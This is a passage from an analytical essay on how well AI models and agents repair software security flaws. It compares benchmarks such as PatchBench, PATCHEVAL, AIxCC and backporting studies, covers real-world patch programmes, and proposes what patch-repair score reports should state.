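Of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, the researchers put 15 in the downstream group and 3 in the group with overly broad checks. So most of these behavioural failures also began with Codex failing to find the root cause.

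PatchBench probably makes that failure look more common than it is in ordinary work, because developers fixed all of its flaws in code outside the crash trace, while they did so for fewer than a third of the flaws in SEC-bench. An agent that always looks near the crash will therefore search the right area more often on ordinary flaws than on PatchBench.

### What newer models might change

The most recent models in PatchBench's published results are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and both have successors. With the same OpenHands software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of tasks and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%, although both stopped nearly all the original PoCs. Today's best models would probably score higher than 59%, but it is unclear by how much.

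More recent scores come from a different benchmark, *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3%. The gain is small, and it doesn't show whether patches became more correct because the benchmark scores finding and patching bugs together.

Recent flaws are also useful here because a model is less likely to have trained on their patches. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, researchers used ChatGPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to generate 6,480 patches for six such flaws, including ones in the Linux kernel and Chrome. Of the 6,080 patches they analysed, 26% fixed the flaw without changing the application's behaviour. The large number of patches makes this result look more precise than it is, because one or two difficult flaws out of six could lower the average considerably.

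### Knowing the remedy, finding the cause and fitting the repair

When a model fails to repair a common flaw, the reason is rarely that it can't produce the standard fix. Models repaired almost every SQL injection in Rashidi's test, and many of the wrong patches in PatchBench are standard fixes, such as bounds checks, null checks and larger buffers.

In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to repair 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python code. They gave the models the vulnerable function, details of the flaw and an example of an earlier fix for the same type of weakness. The models repaired an average of 41 flaws, but only 25 when the researchers withheld the details and the example. The details explain what is wrong with the program as well as what type of weakness it has, so the drop may reflect worse diagnosis rather than ignorance of the remedy.

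*SecRTL-Bench* (2026), a study of flaws in code for computer chips, found that information about types of weakness made models significantly better at naming the flaw but did not consistently help them locate or repair it. Successful repair seemed to depend more on locating the flaw than on naming it.

Wei and colleagues also measured how knowing a flaw's location affects repair. When agents had to find the vulnerable function themselves, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 53 repairs to 32, and OpenHands with the same model fell from 49 to 43. In a separate test, three models repaired an average of 46 flaws when told only which function was vulnerable, 54 when also told the exact lines, and 43 when pointed to a line more than five lines from the flaw.

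Even when told the exact lines to edit and given a description and an example, those models repaired fewer than a quarter of the flaws. They still had to choose the right condition, handle failure properly and leave the rest of the program working. Across all the models and agents, the success rate fell from 32.5% when the developers had changed at most five lines to 7.7% when they had changed more than 20.

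Gemini 2.5 Pro could correct many of these failures with feedback. When Wei and colleagues showed it why its patch had failed and let it retry up to five times, its repairs rose from 52 to 122. Some of the additional patches may have passed the tests without fully removing the flaw, since the same tests provided both the feedback and the score. But the improvement suggests that the model often had the knowledge needed for a working repair and made mistakes in fitting it to the code.

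Finding the root cause therefore seems to be the main difficulty when the crash happens far from the defect, as in PatchBench. When the location is known, fitting the fix to the program becomes the larger problem, at least for the 2025 models that Wei and colleagues tested. For newer models it is harder to tell how many failures come from each problem, because either one can lead to a misplaced check. One way to find out would be to rerun PatchBench with a short description of each root cause in the prompt. Diagnosis would have been the obstacle in the newly solved tasks, and most of the remaining failures would come from fitting the fix to the code.

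## What the distinction means for defending real software

Whether a model recalls patches or applies fix patterns matters more for some defensive jobs than for others. A defender may need to repair a flaw that nobody has fixed before, or port a published fix to an older version or a copy of the same code. Other jobs fall between these two, such as repairing a flaw that closely resembles an old one or one that an earlier patch only partly removed.

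### New flaws

A new flaw has no patch to recall, so a model has to rely on fix patterns and what it can work out from the code. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) came close to testing this. In its August 2025 final, systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching open-source C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and repairing them. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

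*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final contained 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of them by hand to keep them out of training data. Because this is expensive, Shen and colleagues moved known flaws into altered code instead.

Purpose-written flaws have no developer patch in the training data, but a model could still have used memory to fix them. The organisers took inspiration from historical flaws, so a model might have adapted an old patch. If they created a flaw by removing a check from published code, a model that remembered the published version could have put the check back.

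By the paper's count, the seven systems together patched 43 of the 63 flaws. This figure reflects engineering as well as repair ability. One team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches, and at least two others probably ran out of disk space on Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte.

Zhang and colleagues measured repair separately by giving two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, each flaw, the input that triggers it, and the sanitizer report. They chose a language model with a training cutoff of October 2024, before the final. Each agent could write up to nine patches per flaw. Two experts then read the patches that passed every automatic check.

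| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Correct after expert review | Wrong despite passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 45.6% |

The two most accurate of the high-scoring teams did better than the simpler agents. About 16% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were wrong, as were about 21% of those from Trail of Bits, the security company that built Buttercup. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the competition, so a patch that only stopped the crash earned nothing. The comparison is rough, because the teams chose which patches to submit and did not all patch the same flaws. The more accurate teams tested their patches against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the patched program or used a model to criticise the patch.

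The two simpler agents repaired 36 flaws between them. Zhang and colleagues describe these as mostly textbook vulnerabilities with well-known fix patterns, such as bounds checks, null checks and safe settings for XML parsers. A few were backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag", and an agent only had to delete them. So applying known patterns is probably enough on its own to repair many new flaws of familiar kinds.

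The wrong patches often applied a familiar pattern badly. For infinite loops, agents tended to cap the number of iterations instead of correcting the loop. In Wireshark, some patches used the length stated in the packet instead of the length the program had verified. A patch meant to stop archives from writing outside their directory in the Java library Commons Compress rewrote symbolic links as absolute paths, when it should only have checked where they led.

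The finalists also found 25 previously unreported real flaws in 10 projects and patched 12 of the flaws. These cases are the competition's clearest evidence on whether AI can repair real software without recalling a patch, because no developer had yet fixed the flaws and no organiser had designed them. But 25 is a small number, and the systems ran on models from 2025, so today's models would probably do better.

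### Patches generated, reviewed and merged

AI companies have since published results from real projects, but they count different things. A model may generate a patch that no person approves, and a reviewer may approve a patch that the project never merges.

Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to company researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Some of these may have hardened existing code instead of repairing newly found flaws, since CodeMender does both. At that stage, human researchers reviewed every patch before submission (Google DeepMind, 2025).

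Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the service now attaches a patch to some of its reports on memory errors in C and C++, after checking that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes functional tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also review the patches. The announcement gives no figure for how many of the patches maintainers have accepted.

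OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches across 19 projects. Engineers from Trail of Bits worked on these with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The engineers reviewed every issue before it reached a maintainer and helped develop the patches. The merged patches therefore show what engineers and models can do together, but it is unclear how much of the code the models wrote.

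The most detailed figures come from Anthropic (2026), whose Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and maintainers had fixed 629.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once anyone's fix has landed after the report, so the 629 fixes are not a count of AI-written patches. The fixed share, about 12%, is therefore a poor measure of how well Claude repairs code. It mainly reflects how quickly maintainers can deal with reports, many of which are recent. In May, the figures were 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). Part of the rise since then comes from Anthropic removing duplicates from the reported total in November.

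The 72 fixes and the "dozens" show that maintainers merge patches produced with AI after people have checked them. None of the figures above gives an acceptance rate for AI-written patches, which would require the numbers submitted and rejected.

Nearly half of the CVE records Anthropic had published by November are for out-of-bounds writes. One, in ImageMagick, is a string copy without a bounds check, so the standard fix pattern probably applies directly. Another is in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, where an array had room for 22 protocol extensions but the program supported 23. A check that rejected the last extension would prevent the overflow but could break valid connections, so the better repair is probably a larger array, as in tpm2-tss. Familiar patterns are still useful for new flaws, but a model has to choose the right one.

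### Known flaws in other copies

After a project publishes a fix, the same flaw can remain in older versions, forks and copies bundled with other software. Qi and colleagues found 830 CVE records with separate patches for different branches or projects. When a model repairs these remaining copies, remembering the published fix is useful and legitimate.

A defender who knows about the fix can put the published patch in the prompt, which is more reliable than the model's memory. Recall is probably most useful when the model recognises a known flaw that nobody had noticed in a bundled file.

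A bug is much easier to fix when the tool already has a patch for it. A second paper titled *SoK* (2026), on operating-system kernel bugs, reports that models repaired at most 6% of 80 hard kernel crashes. By contrast, FixMorph, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, correctly adapted 75% of 350 Linux patches to earlier versions. The tasks differ, but the paper's explanation is convincing: a tool that adapts a patch doesn't have to invent the fix.

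However, the 75% depends heavily on the test. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored FixMorph at 28% under a stricter common standard, on a different selection of patches. The benchmark has 1,234 backports in C and C++. The best tool was PortGPT, an agent that runs on GPT-4o. This table shows its results on the 634 backports from 2024 or later. An attempt succeeded if the result matched the maintainers' own backport, or if it was close and human reviewers judged it equivalent.

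| Change that the original patch needed | Backports | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 85.2% |
| A different location | 297 | 74.4% |
| Different names or other small edits | 79 | 49.4% |
| A different structure or logic | 96 | 24.0% |

PortGPT had the original patch in every case, so the drop shows how much work adaptation can take. One of the hardest cases concerns `io_uring`, a Linux interface for reading and writing data. The change seems to add an option and not to repair a flaw, but a security patch could run into the same problem. In Linux, the new value travels inside a structure called `ext_arg`. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, uses an older kernel without that structure:

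```c
/* Linux */
if (ext_arg->iowait && current_pending_io())
    current->in_iowait = 1;

/* GrapheneOS */
if (iowait && current_pending_io())
    current->in_iowait = 1;
```

Copying the Linux lines would fail because they refer to a structure that does not exist. A programmer has to pass `iowait` separately through a chain of four functions. PortGPT edited two places in header files, one of them incorrectly, and missed all eight edits to the functions themselves.

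Even an arbitrary detail copied from the original patch can make a port fail. In several ports for Fast-DDS, a communication library, the tools kept the logging call `logError` although the older version used `EPROSIMA_LOG_ERROR`. A compiler catches a missing name like that, but not a function that exists in both versions and behaves differently, a problem Yang and colleagues found in 6.7% of the 120 failures they examined.

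The researchers also ran 45 of the backports against a proof-of-concept exploit and the developers' tests. PortGPT passed both for 36, compared with 17 for SWE-agent, a general coding agent using the same model. Twelve of the 45 needed a different structure from the original patch. Of these, PortGPT matched the maintainers' version exactly in only two but passed both checks in six. Requiring an exact match would therefore have missed most of the working repairs in this group.

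GPT-4o is now an old model, so current agents would probably do better. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) compared tools on 202 backports in Python, Java and JavaScript. An agent also beat the older porting tools, especially when the patch needed a different structure or logic, although results varied between languages.

If contamination depends on what a score is meant to measure, a model's exposure to the original patch doesn't invalidate its backporting score, because the patch is part of the task. Exposure to the maintainers' own backport could invalidate the score, because that backport contains the adaptation being tested.

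### Variants and incomplete fixes

An old patch sometimes covers only some of the repairs needed. Five of the AIxCC flaws were buffer overflows in the same long function of shadowsocks-libev, a proxy program. Three systems patched some of these flaws without an input that triggered them, although two of the three normally need one to write a patch. Zhang and colleagues explain that some systems detected the repeated mistake and fixed every instance together. Once a system had identified the cause of one overflow, it could apply the same fix pattern to the rest without recalling an earlier patch.

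Knowledge of particular old flaws can also help locate new ones in other projects. Trail of Bits built a pipeline that extracts patterns from past CVEs and searches other code for similar mistakes. OpenAI reports that the pipeline found many additional issues but does not give a number. Once a flaw is found, the fix pattern is a starting point for the repair, but the details still have to come from the new code, as with the eCryptfs sister patch, which needed a different exit.

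A repair can also miss a copy of the vulnerable code within the same project. In Mongoose, a networking library, the testers built the program from a single file that combined the library's source files. The crash report listed the original files, so agents patched those and left the combined file vulnerable.

A model that recalls the developers' patch may still produce a bad repair, because many of the first patches that Qi and colleagues studied were incomplete or introduced a new bug. If a model reproduced the first patch for the XFS flaw, an attacker could still get past the check with a negative count. The patch would look like a good repair on a similarity score because it would closely match the developers' patch.

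Incomplete patches can stay in public code for some time. Of the 518 cases for which the study lists a delay, 182 took more than a day to complete and 37 took more than 30 days. Copies made in that period may never receive the later patch, and a model can learn from those copies.

Vulnerability records do not always link to a lasting repair. In 127 of them, the linked commits include one that introduced the flaw, sometimes labelled "patch". A model trained on such links could learn the flaw as if it were the repair. Other links lead to temporary measures. Chamilo, a learning platform, let attackers upload dangerous files. Its developers first blocked direct access to the upload directories, then added a filter 16 days later. A model that recalled only the first change would restrict access more than necessary.

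Existing tools are little help in spotting an incomplete fix. Qi and colleagues tested seven specialised detection models on code from before and after the final patch, and all seven were right less than half the time. They did not test large language models, because their training data might have included the patches. For now, a defender who reuses an old patch should look for later corrections and test with inputs that the first version would have let through.

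### What a score report should state

A single success rate cannot serve all these jobs. The same four facts matter for each, but the details differ:

| | New flaw | Known flaw in another copy | Variant or incomplete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | When any copy of the fix, or of the code before someone inserted the flaw, became public, compared with the training cutoff | Whether the maintainers' backport was public before the cutoff | Which related patches were public before the cutoff, and how similar they are |
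| Weakness class | Number of flaws and successes in each class | The same, broken down by how much adaptation the patch needs | The same, with separate results for variants and incomplete fixes |
| Help given | Crash report, PoC, location, hints about the fix, web access, number of attempts | The same, plus whether the model received the original patch and the target file | The same, plus any earlier patches or descriptions of the related flaw |
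| Validation | Further triggering inputs, checks of normal behaviour, expert review | A build, PoC and tests for the target version | Inputs for every affected place, including ones that get past the first patch |

A report on work with real projects should also give separate counts of patches generated, approved by reviewers, submitted, merged and rejected. It should include who wrote the patches and how many needed a later correction.

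A report on Claude Code's result on the AIxCC flaws might state that the agent repaired 33 of 63, with up to nine attempts at each. Patches for 53 flaws passed the automatic checks, but two experts read them and rejected those for 20. The agent received the triggering input and the sanitizer report. The organisers had written most of the flaws for a final held after the model's training cutoff, but had based them on older ones. The 63 flaws cover 34 types of weakness, fewer than two per type on average, so the report should list the result for each flaw instead of percentages by type.
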